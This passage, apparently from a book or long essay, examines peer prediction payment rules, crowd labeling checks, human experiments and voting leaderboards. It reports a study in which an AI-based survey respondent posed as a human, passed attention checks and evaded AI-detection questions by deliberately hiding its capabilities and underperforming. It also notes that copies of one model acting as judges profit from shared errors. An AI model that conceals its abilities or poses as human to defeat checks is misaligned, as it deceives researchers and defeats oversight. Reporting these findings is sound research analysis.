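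| What both judges do | Match on the same item | Match across items | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly, 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.6152 | 0.0648 |
| Report honestly, 60% accurate | 0.52 | 0.5128 | 0.0072 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Say "good" at random 90% of the time | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

The difference between strong and weak judges is large here too, though smaller than under the logarithmic score. If examining an item costs 1, the operator must multiply payments by about 15 for judges who are right 80% of the time and about 139 for those who are right 60% of the time. Judges who do no better than chance earn nothing at any multiplier.

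The operator doesn't need to know π or q, and the judges don't need to make forecasts. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays any judge more. An equilibrium in which every judge looks carefully and then reports the opposite pays the same, but they consider it unnatural and risky. Their proofs assume that every judge who makes an effort is right more than half the time, that items look alike until somebody examines them, and that judges don't know who else is grading the same item.

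As with planted flags, the proofs assume that judges make mistakes independently. Suppose that all the judges are copies of one model that is right 80% of the time. They always match on the common item, even when they are wrong, and match across items with probability 0.6152 as before. Each copy earns 0.385 per item, about six times as much as an independent judge of the same accuracy. A perfect judge who joined them would match the copies on the common item only when they were right and would earn 0.108, less than a third of what each copy earns.

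### More than two grades

Many judging tasks use a scale, which creates another loophole. Each entry in the invented example below is the probability that two honest judges give a particular pair of grades when they grade the same item, minus the probability that they give that pair when they grade different items.

| | Second judge: good | Second judge: fair | Second judge: poor |
|---|---|---|---|
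| First judge: good | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| First judge: fair | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| First judge: poor | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.13 |

If the operator pays only for exact matches, honest judges earn 0.22, the sum of the diagonal. But when one judge reports "good", the other is more likely than usual to report "fair". If both judges report "fair" items as "good", these mixed pairs also count as matches, and the judges earn 0.26.

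Shnayder and colleagues solve this with a rule called *Correlated Agreement*, which treats every pair of grades with a positive entry as a match. Honest judges then earn the sum of all the positive entries, 0.26, and gain nothing by merging two grades. The operator needs to know only which entries are positive, and can estimate that from the reports given enough tasks. The required number of tasks grows with the cube of the number of grades, so moving from two grades to five requires about sixteen times as many.

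They prove a property they call *informed truthfulness*. No combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the item pays strictly less. Other strategies that use the judge's information may tie with honesty, as merging "good" and "fair" does in the example. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that a judge whose partner is honest faces no such ties if no two rows and no two columns of the table have the same pattern of signs. The example doesn't meet this condition because the rows for "good" and "fair" have the same pattern.

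To see how often these conditions hold, Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another on 104 questions. About a third of the questions with three possible grades met the condition for exact matching to be safe, and none with more possible grades did. Correlated Agreement's stronger guarantee, that merging grades loses money, held for roughly half of the questions.

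### Features that judges can agree on without judging

All of these rules reward judges for a statistical connection between their reports, but the operator can't use them to check what that connection reflects.

Suppose that half the items have some visible feature unrelated to quality, such as a bulleted list. All the judges agree to say "good" when an item has the feature and "bad" when it doesn't. They match on every common item and on half the pairs of different items, so the multi-task rule pays each of them 0.5 per item. Honest judging earns 0.0648 and takes more effort. Even perfect judges would earn only 0.18, because 90% of the work is good and their verdicts rarely vary.

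A feature like this is a *cheap signal*, a surface property that judges can agree on without assessing quality. It doesn't need to be as convenient as in the example. Judges who base their reports on a feature that appears in only 3.4% of items earn as much as honest judges with 80% accuracy. If the feature appears in half the items, they earn as much even if each of them recognizes it correctly only 68% of the time.

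Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) based a general argument against peer prediction on this in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. They prove that no payment rule can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable equilibrium if it works without prior knowledge of how judges' observations are distributed.

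The proof starts with any two kinds of observation that a payment rule can get judges to report honestly, where the first pays at least as much as the second. In some settings, the first comes from a superficial signal and the second from careful assessment. The operator sees only reports, so it cannot tell these settings from ones where the two are swapped. If careful assessment also takes effort, there are settings in which every judge strictly prefers the superficial signal.

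The table compares the average pay per item under four rules, using the numbers from the earlier examples. The square-root rule comes from *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015). Gao and colleagues describe a version that divides the payment for a match by the square root of how often two judges both give that verdict.

| Rule | All judges honest | All always say "good" | All report the feature |
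|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.17 | 1 | 2 |
| Square-root rule | 1.08 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Multi-task rule | 0.065 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three of the four rules pay more for honesty than for a constant verdict, but all of them pay more for reporting the feature than for honesty. The Bayesian truth serum is a partial exception because it pays nothing extra for a feature that every judge sees identically. The judges then also predict one another's reports perfectly, so no report is more common than predicted. But if the feature appears in half the items and judges recognize it 80% of the time, the first part of the score averages 0.126, compared with 0.059 for honest judging.

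Honesty remains an equilibrium under all of these rules except plain agreement. Under the multi-task rule, a single judge who reports the feature while everyone else is honest earns 0. Two judges who use different methods earn nothing from each other, so when a share s of judges report the feature, those judges earn 0.5s on average and the honest judges earn 0.0648(1 − s). Reporting the feature therefore earns more once s passes about 11%, even if honest judging takes no effort. Judges might pass that share without coordinating if enough of them are lazy in the same way.

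### Can better rules solve the problem?

Theorists have continued to strengthen the guarantees. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a family of rules by Kong and Schoenebeck that pay according to the mutual information between two judges' reports, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. These rules allow any pattern of dependence between judges. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2020), Liu, Wang and Chen seek rules that make honesty the best choice whatever the other judges do. The theorem that Qiu and colleagues rely on guarantees that, if participants share starting beliefs, no equilibrium pays any of them more than honesty does.

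Results about the most profitable equilibrium address the older complaint that judges could earn more by always saying "good". They don't address the objection from Gao and colleagues if they assume that a judge has only one source of information about each item. Shnayder and colleagues concede that, as of 2016, every model in the literature made this assumption. They reply that judges have no reason to switch if the sum of the positive entries in a table like the one above is larger for honest grading than for grading on any other feature they could use. In the running example, the sums are 0.0648 for honest grading and 0.5 for the other feature, so the condition fails. It is easiest to satisfy when judges are accurate and quality varies a lot, neither of which is true when weak judges grade mostly good work.

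An operator who knows about the feature can remove the reward for reporting it. The operator groups the items by whether they have the feature, then computes the deduction from different items in the same group. Judges who report the feature then match across items every time, so they earn 0. Honest judges still earn 0.0648 if the feature is unrelated to quality. If 98% of the items with the feature are good and 82% of those without it are good, honest judges earn about 0.060.

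The operator can correct only for features it has thought of. Judges who can no longer coordinate on bulleted lists can switch to length, and when the operator corrects for length, they can switch to the first letter of the title. Gao and colleagues note that judges could also scramble an item's description with a fixed formula to get a number that looks random but is the same for all of them. Correcting for ten yes-or-no features at once divides the items into 1,024 groups, many of which may be too small for a reliable comparison. This remedy therefore works better against judges' habits, such as a preference for long answers, than against deliberate coordination.

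### Adding some ground truth

Gao and colleagues propose checking a random sample of verdicts against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. They compare a hybrid design, which uses peer prediction to pay judges whose verdicts are not checked, with a simpler one that pays those judges a fixed sum.

Suppose the trusted evaluator is always right, examining an item costs a judge 1, and the operator multiplies all payments by 100. When the operator checks a verdict, the judge's pay follows the multi-task formula, with the evaluator in place of the second judge. An honest judge with 80% accuracy earns 10.8 per check on average, and a judge who reports the feature earns 0. Under the simpler design, honest work earns more than it costs if the operator checks more than 1/10.8 of the verdicts, or about 9%.

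Under the hybrid design, the judges can still earn 50 on every unchecked item if they all report the feature, but only 6.48 if they report honestly. The operator has to check about 82% of verdicts before honesty becomes the more profitable equilibrium. In this example, the operator needs nine times as many checks with peer prediction as without it.

Gao and colleagues prove more generally that the simpler design needs no more checks than the hybrid one, for all the peer prediction rules they knew of that work without prior knowledge and with as few as three judges. It also gives a stronger guarantee, since each judge's best choice no longer depends on what the others do. A peer prediction payment gives a judge more reason to be honest if the others are honest, but if the others coordinate on a feature, it adds a reason to join them, which the checks must outweigh. The design's simplicity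 may also be an advantage. Lehmann (2024), in a review of truth serums and related rules, suggests that simple and intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

The comparison depends on the risk that judges settle on the bad equilibrium. If they would settle on honesty anyway, peer prediction needs no checks, while the simpler design still needs a 9% check rate. Early experiments with human participants gave conflicting results on whether people do settle on honesty.

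Researchers also disagree about the cost of random checks. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed them as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate judges, while Gao and colleagues assume that rewards are grades or points, which the operator can hand out freely. When rewards are paid in money, rare checks run into the same limits as large penalties for producers. If the operator checks only 1% of verdicts, the multiplier has to rise to about 926, and one unlucky check could cost a judge that much for a task that takes 1 unit of effort.

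Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that if every judge has some chance, however small, of being compared with a trusted evaluator who is honest and right more than half the time, it is no longer an equilibrium for all judges to make no effort. Constant and random verdicts earn exactly 0 under their rule, so even a small expected gain from honesty is enough to break that equilibrium, once the operator has scaled payments to cover the effort. The proof doesn't cover verdicts based on easily observed signals, which earn far more than 0.

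A design by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, does better by arranging student graders in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and the operator compares each lower layer with the one above it. If the top layer grades honestly, the students below can match it only by grading honestly too, and so on down to the last layer. Reporting a feature earns nothing, because the graders above are not reporting it. The drawback is that students are no longer interchangeable, and each has to know their layer.

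All of these designs need an evaluator who can tell good work from bad. In the simpler design's example, if the trusted evaluator is right only 60% of the time, an honest judge's gain per check falls from 10.8 to 2.16, and the share of verdicts that need checking rises from 9% to 46%. If the producer is so capable that the evaluator does no better than chance, no amount of checking makes honest judging profitable.

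## Trials of peer prediction with human participants

The theorems about peer prediction show that honesty is one stable outcome, usually among several, so people paid under these rules may settle on a different one. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on how people behave under such rules. They hired players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, and told them a story about Halloween.

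In the story, children visit a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The house is equally likely to be one where 20% of the candies are M&M's or one where 70% are, and the children don't know which. Each player secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown cannot check, so he pays each player based on how the players' claims compare.

Groups of three or four people played 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each person earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. 1,988 people who had passed a quiz on the rules played 861 games. Both totals include a comparison group that played alone for flat pay.

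One rule paid players only for agreement. They got $1.50 if their claim matched another player's and $0.10 otherwise. A player does best by being honest if the other player is honest, because whichever candy a player gets, the other player probably has the same kind. But honest players match only 63% of the time and earn $0.98 on average, while players who all claim the same candy every time earn $1.50.

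| Payment rule | Games that ended with everyone honest | Games that ended in the most common uninformative pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | About 5% | 46% (all claim M&M's) |
| Every match pays the same | Under 4% | 36% (all claim gummy bears) |
| Four players, identical claims are not stable | None | 11% (near-random claims) |
| Four players, identical claims pay very little | None | Under 2% (all claim M&M's) |

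Gao, Mao and colleagues designed the last two rules to discourage identical claims. The rules did that, but they didn't make players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players made near-random claims, perhaps because the payment table was too complex to work out.

In the comparison group, each person received a flat $0.90 per round. Two thirds of these players were honest throughout, compared with 15% to 20% under three of the peer prediction rules. They also played alone, so part of the difference may have come from having nobody to coordinate with.

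The players who coordinated knew which candy they had and could have reported it without effort. In exit surveys, players under the agreement rule said they had deliberately settled on reporting gummy bears after realizing that others were more likely to receive them.

Because the task required no effort, it also made flat pay look good. Most real judging does take effort, and a flat fee gives people no reason to make it. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) raises another objection. Players saw only the payoffs, whereas someone running a real survey would want to encourage them to answer truthfully.

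### Telling people that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, encouraged truthful answers. They asked people which names, products and technical terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up. Some participants earned money according to their truth serum scores, while others received a flat fee or a random chance of a prize. Within each group, some also earned a bonus of 10 or 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognize.

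| Payment | Invented items "recognized," campus study (133 people) | Invented items "recognized," online study (117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee or random prize | 20% | 24% |
| Flat fee or random prize, plus bonus for claims | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum, plus bonus for claims | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum nearly cancelled the effect of the bonus, and participants still recognized about as many real items as those paid a flat fee with no bonus. In another experiment, with 70 people and a bonus for claims, participants who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those paid using the truth serum.

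Participants read in the instructions that an MIT professor had invented the scoring, that the journal *Science* had published it, and that people who tell the truth score higher overall, but they never saw the formula. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that most truth serum trials test only whether people believe the claim. A false claim might work just as well. In a study by Frank and colleagues (2017) that Lehmann reviews, people reported coin flips and dice rolls and earned more for some results than for others. Telling them that truthful people score higher reduced exaggeration, but showing them their scores after each report added little.

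Weaver and Prelec found some evidence that the scores themselves matter. They gave 27 people the same survey without explaining the payments or asking for honesty, and after each answer showed them what they had earned. These participants claimed 19% of the invented items overall, more than the 13% in the group that had been told honesty pays. Their rate fell during the survey. In the last quarter it was lower than in both the truth serum group and the flat-fee group, but only the difference from the flat-fee group was statistically significant.

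But Weaver and Prelec paid these 27 people from a fixed table of scores, calculated from the answers of earlier participants who had heard that honesty pays. The 27 were therefore not playing a peer prediction game with one another. The experiment shows that people can learn to be honest when their reference group already is, but not that a group would become honest without an honest reference group.

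Prelec and two colleagues also used the truth serum in a 2012 survey of American psychologists. More than 2,000 answered questions about ten questionable research practices, and the researchers donated to charity on their behalf. The researchers told one group that the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were. In that group, 35% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted, compared with 27% of the control group. For falsifying data, the figures were 1.7% and 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the other differences were small.

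The researchers could not check the answers, so they had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. Lehmann also points out that the truth serum makes honesty the best reply only if everyone else is honest, but the researchers evidently expected some psychologists to lie, because the survey asked what share of those who had used each practice would admit it.

Promising people that honesty pays doesn't always work as well as it did for Weaver and Prelec. In their last experiment, 114 people voted on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to a public arts agency. The share in favor was 44% when the vote was real, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical with truth serum pay. In a similar study by Barrage and Lee (2010), which Lehmann describes, the shares were 40%, 81% and 66%. The promise affected only women and inexperienced participants in that study.

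Explaining the payments in full could make participants less truthful. *Belief Elicitation* tests a different rule, which pays people for reporting a probability they already know. When participants received clear information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40% and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

Paying people to be honest also doesn't correct sincere mistakes. In Weaver and Prelec's online study, 54% of the truth serum group claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction," and 43% claimed to know a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. These rates were about the same in the control group, probably because participants, who were outmatched judges on these items, confused them with real ones.

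### When a good answer takes work

Peer prediction looks better in experiments where participants have to work for their information. Lehmann describes one by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022), in which people were shown two boxes of colored marbles and guessed which was the true one. They could draw a marble from the true box as a clue, but only after completing an extra unpaid task. Some bet on which box was the true one, some received a flat fee, and some bet on what other participants would say. The experimenters explained the payments in full and did not suggest that honesty was best.

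People who bet on the right box worked hardest for clues, but those who bet on one another's answers still worked harder than those paid a flat fee. The extra clues also made guesses more accurate. This is good evidence that peer-based pay can reduce laziness, at least on a simple task where everyone can understand a clue.

In another trial from Lehmann's review, Karger and colleagues (2021) gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. Some participants were rewarded for predicting the forecasts of a separate group of proven forecasters. They were more accurate than participants on flat pay and about as accurate as participants paid according to the actual outcomes. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as this second group. But the proven forecasters earned money for real accuracy, so ordinary participants had a trustworthy reference to match. The design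 therefore resembles the layered grading scheme of de Alfaro and colleagues more than peer prediction among equals.

Mandal and colleagues (2020) compared four payment schemes for forecasts on Mechanical Turk. According to Lehmann, forecast accuracy didn't differ significantly between the schemes, and the average error in every group was larger than random guessing would produce. The participants seem to have had no useful knowledge to report, so no payment rule could have elicited any.

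There is little evidence from peer grading. Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used a version of the peer truth serum in a real class, and Timko and colleagues (2023) used one to collect self-reports from online workers. Both teams explained the basic features of the rule, and Lehmann reports that both found small but significant improvements in data quality. It is unclear whether participants understood how the rule worked. In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues knew of no systematic studies of peer prediction in large online courses, though they mentioned the on-campus experiment by Radanovic and colleagues.

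### Finding a better-informed minority

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the truth serum's two questions to choose a group's answer instead of setting its members' pay. They ask each person for an answer and for a forecast of how others will answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people forecast, which they call the *surprisingly popular* answer.

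Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. If people know these figures and start out thinking the two cases equally likely, they will forecast on average that 73% will say yes. Only 60% do, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

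Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, with 20 to 51 people answering each set. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The art results show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting a high price when about 25% of them voted for it.

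For the method to work, a minority must know the answer and the forecasts must reveal the majority's overconfidence. The method reduced errors by only 14% on the general knowledge questions that Prelec and colleagues gave to Mechanical Turk workers. The average forecast was close to an even split on 81% of those questions, compared with 22% in the other studies, so the method had few chances to overturn the majority.

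Later tests gave mixed results. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* applies the method to football games, US elections and basketball games. Lehmann found no advantage over simpler methods in these results, but noted that participants did barely better than chance, so there was little knowledge to extract. Wilkening and colleagues (2022) confirmed the original findings, but in their own study the method did not significantly beat majority vote. Palley and Soll (2019) tested related methods, which helped most in artificial coin-flipping tasks and less with grocery prices. For basketball games, the methods reduced error by only about 1%.

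Nobody's pay in the original studies depended on which answer was surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues warn that people who want a particular answer to win could give dishonestly low forecasts for it. In the Philadelphia example, "yes" would win if 19% of respondents, otherwise typical of the group, forecast that nobody would say yes, even if they didn't change their own answers. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with truth serum payments, but that again raises the question of how people respond to those payments.

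### Participants who study the rule

A typical *Trick or Treat* game lasted five minutes, and the bonus was capped at $1.50. Nearly half the groups still found the most profitable uninformative pattern under the first rule, without their members talking to one another. People with more money at stake and a way to communicate would probably find such patterns more easily. But the groups were small and kept the same members throughout. A large system can match judges at random for each item, and Gao, Mao and colleagues propose testing whether this makes coordination harder.

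The successful truth serum trials are weaker evidence about professional judges, because participants had only one session, were not given the formula and had no partners to plan with. Weaver and Prelec suggest that explaining the system in detail could encourage people to game it. In a network with public payment rules, participants can look up the formula and test strategies for months.

Participants might discover that the truth serum can reward exaggeration once enough people exaggerate. In the campus study, Weaver and Prelec calculated truth serum scores for the group that earned a bonus for claiming to recognize items but wasn't paid for those scores. Claiming to recognize an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.08 for denying it.

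Lehmann found a similar problem in Zhou and colleagues' (2019) study of energy price forecasts. Experts who predicted that oil prices would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have earned high scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26% to 50% would have earned negative ones. An expert who expected a 40% rise could have scored better by reporting 20% or 60%.

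## The record of crowdsourced labeling and crowd voting

Requesters who buy crowd labels rely mainly on two checks: redundancy, which means giving the same item to several workers, and gold questions.

### Asking several workers

Suppose three workers sort the same images into two categories. Each is right 70% of the time, and they make mistakes independently. All three are right on 34.3% of images (0.7³), and exactly two are right on another 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

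Some images fool most people. If each worker labels only 40% of these images correctly, a majority vote of three workers is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more workers lowers that accuracy further.

| Workers | One worker | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 70% | 78.4% | 92.2% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
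| All copy one source that is right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Redundancy thus corrects careless mistakes but amplifies errors when most workers lack the necessary skill. It doesn't help when workers copy each other. Even two copiers among three workers cancel the benefit, because their shared label always wins the vote. The requester may not notice, since copied labels look more reliable. Three independent workers with 70% accuracy all agree on only 37% of images, while three copiers agree on all of them.

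### Estimating each worker's accuracy

A majority vote gives careful and careless workers equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate workers' accuracy and the true answers together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they designed it to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers.

The method gives each worker a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how often the worker gives each answer for each true answer. In the procedure described in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), the computer estimates the true answers from the workers' responses and their current confusion matrices. It then uses those estimates to update the matrices, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A worker who always says "good" ends up with no influence, because that response is equally likely whatever the truth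 is.

This can work without an answer key because patterns of agreement contain information about accuracy. Suppose worker A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. Two workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A agrees with B on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). A also agrees with C on 58%, and B agrees with C on 52%. For any two workers with accuracies p and q,

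2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The left side is 0.16 for each of A's pairs and 0.04 for the pair B and C. Multiplying A's two values and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90%. If the requester then sides with A whenever B and C both disagree with A, 90% of the labels will be right, compared with 79.2% under a simple majority.

The same agreement rates would appear if A were right 10% of the time and B and C 40%. The requester must assume that workers usually do better than chance, and this assumption leads to the wrong answers on images that fool most people.

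The method also assumes that, given the true answer, workers' mistakes are independent. If C copies B, the two agree on every item, and the third value becomes 1 instead of 0.04. The calculation then puts B's and C's accuracy at 100% and A's at 58%. A majority vote would also follow the copiers, but it wouldn't rate them as perfect. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, found more generally that majority voting holds up better than the Dawid-Skene method when that method's assumptions are wrong.

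Researchers now apply the method to machine labelers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to combine labels from two language models, again assuming independence. The rate at which two models agree isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is, so the estimates depend heavily on 400 human labels. Without them, a mistake that both models tended to make would look like a correct answer.

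### Gold questions in practice

Gold questions give the requester some ground truth. Suppose a worker must get at least 8 of 10 yes-or-no gold questions right. Someone who guesses passes 5% of the time, a worker with 70% accuracy passes 38% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy passes 93% of the time. A short test therefore catches most people who aren't trying. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions a rule of thumb that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 400 labels would get 20 gold questions.

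Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) write in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that gold questions must have objective answers and resemble ordinary items, and that workers should rarely see the same one twice. Meeting these requirements takes a large set of questions tailored to each job. This is expensive because experts usually write the answers and the requester pays workers for responses that add nothing to the dataset. Requesters therefore keep the set small and reuse it.

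Reusing gold questions makes them recognizable. Checco and colleagues showed that workers who pool what they have seen can often tell which questions are gold, even if the requester varies them automatically. A worker who recognizes the gold questions could neglect the rest. The workers in the experiment spent more time on the questions flagged as gold but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work improved.

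Even when gold questions stay secret, they tend to test easy items, because a requester can write them only where the right answer is clear. They can therefore confirm a worker's effort but are a poor measure of skill on difficult items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which covers people who choose the better of two answers to help train language models, proposes using the pairs whose correct choice is most certain as gold questions. A worker who is right on 95% of clear pairs passes the 8-out-of-10 test 99% of the time. Three such workers will probably all pass, but if each is right on only 40% of the difficult pairs, their majority vote will be wrong on most of them.

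Gold questions also work best for multiple-choice tasks. In object detection, workers mark the objects in a picture, and they can do this roughly or carefully. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tests gold questions that workers know are tests, with feedback on their answers. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterward sustained quality better than either alone, and warnings and bonuses improved it further. These measures address low effort, and they worked on a task that the workers had the skill to do.

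### Workers who hand the task to a language model

Language models gave workers a new way to save effort. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an earlier summarization task on Mechanical Turk and looked for signs of machine-written text in the workers' keystrokes and summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarizing is easy to hand over to a model, and Veselovsky and colleagues caution that the figure may not apply to other tasks.

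A model's summary may be better than a hurried worker's, but it is the wrong data for a requester studying how people write or think. A requester who pays three workers for independent answers may also get one model's answer three times. In both cases, the requester doesn't know how the workers produced their answers and may not be able to tell by reading them more closely.

Surveys use attention checks to catch people who aren't reading. These are a kind of gold question, such as an instruction to select a particular option. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent from OpenAI's o4-mini model. Each run received an invented age, education, income and state of residence, and kept a memory of its earlier answers. The automated respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials.

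Other checks do the opposite and use tasks that a machine can do but most people can't. Westwood's respondent got past these by hiding its ability. One question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the respondent typed 17 every time. So did seven of nine other models. Asked to name state capitals, it got 95.5% right when posing as a person with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% right when posing as a person who hadn't finished high school. Its overall score of 74.8% was still suspiciously high, but making the questions harder doesn't solve the problem if the producer can choose how well to do on them.

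Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood gave the automated respondent a survey, which is much easier than earning money on a commercial platform. On a platform, it would need an account with a credible history and would have to avoid checks that compare its behavior and device across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. One of the five authors works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

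Measurements from 2026 suggest that automated respondents are rare on some platforms and may be common on others. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders test the detector.

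The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives higher figures from a study by Zhang and colleagues. Respondents failed tests for AI 6% of the time on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Verified humans failed them about 2% of the time. If the tests caught every machine and all humans failed at that 2% rate, machines would make up about 4%, 8% and 39% of respondents on the three platforms, respectively.

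The second condition is doubtful, because careless people may fail more often. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, found that people were behind many suspicious Mechanical Turk accounts from 2018 to 2023. When his team showed such respondents pictures of things with different names in American and Indian English, 96% gave the Indian name. In the Prolific-funded study, the flagged responses were also inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the AI chatbots the researchers tested outperformed people on nearly every measure. The researchers therefore suspect that old-fashioned scripts produced the flagged responses.

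People who get help from a model are a more common problem than machines working alone. Westwood cites a 2024 survey on Prolific in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third for writing-heavy tasks. Attention checks can't catch these workers, because both the worker and the model read the question. Platforms now rely more on account histories and records of typing and mouse movements. These give the judge more information about the producer, though Westwood's AI respondent imitated human typing and mouse movements too.

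### How votes become ratings

On public leaderboards, a crowd judges responses produced by AI models. The best-known leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, receives responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better response.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula as the Elo ratings in the oversight games between Guards and Houdinis. The method finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded wins and losses, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the votes between them. Singh, Nan and colleagues point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the method assumes representative comparisons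 and consistent rankings, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C.

The top models are often nearly tied. In the first week of September 2026, the leader had 1507 ± 5 points and the runner-up had 1505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. All of the top ten were within 15 points of the leader, and a model with a 15-point lead should win only 52% of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two well-chosen votes from one set of 57,477 was enough to change the leader, though the two models involved were both versions of GPT-4.

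Arena's voters lose nothing by voting carelessly. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that models could move by up to five places if 10% of votes came from people who didn't care or who wanted a particular model to win. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) warns that deliberate manipulation is possible without defenses such as bot detection, but quotes the operators as saying they knew of no attempts at the time.

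Most voters seem to try. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a section of the site for models that search the web. Three experts reviewed 100 votes and, excluding ties, agreed with the voters 68% of the time. Random voting would have produced 50% agreement. Two independent judges who were each right 80% of the time would also agree 68% of the time. But some of the agreement between voters and experts might come from a shared taste for superficial features, and many of the prompts have no single correct answer.

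### What voters reward

Citations offer a good test of crowd voting because each source can be checked against the claim it is meant to support. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to do this for about 800 conversations. Answers with more supporting citations won more votes (coefficient 0.285), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.273). Between evenly matched models, a one-standard-deviation difference in the number of either kind of citation would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

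The number of citations therefore acts as a low-effort signal of quality. Voters could probably have noticed irrelevant sources by opening the links, but it is likely that few did. However, the data are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

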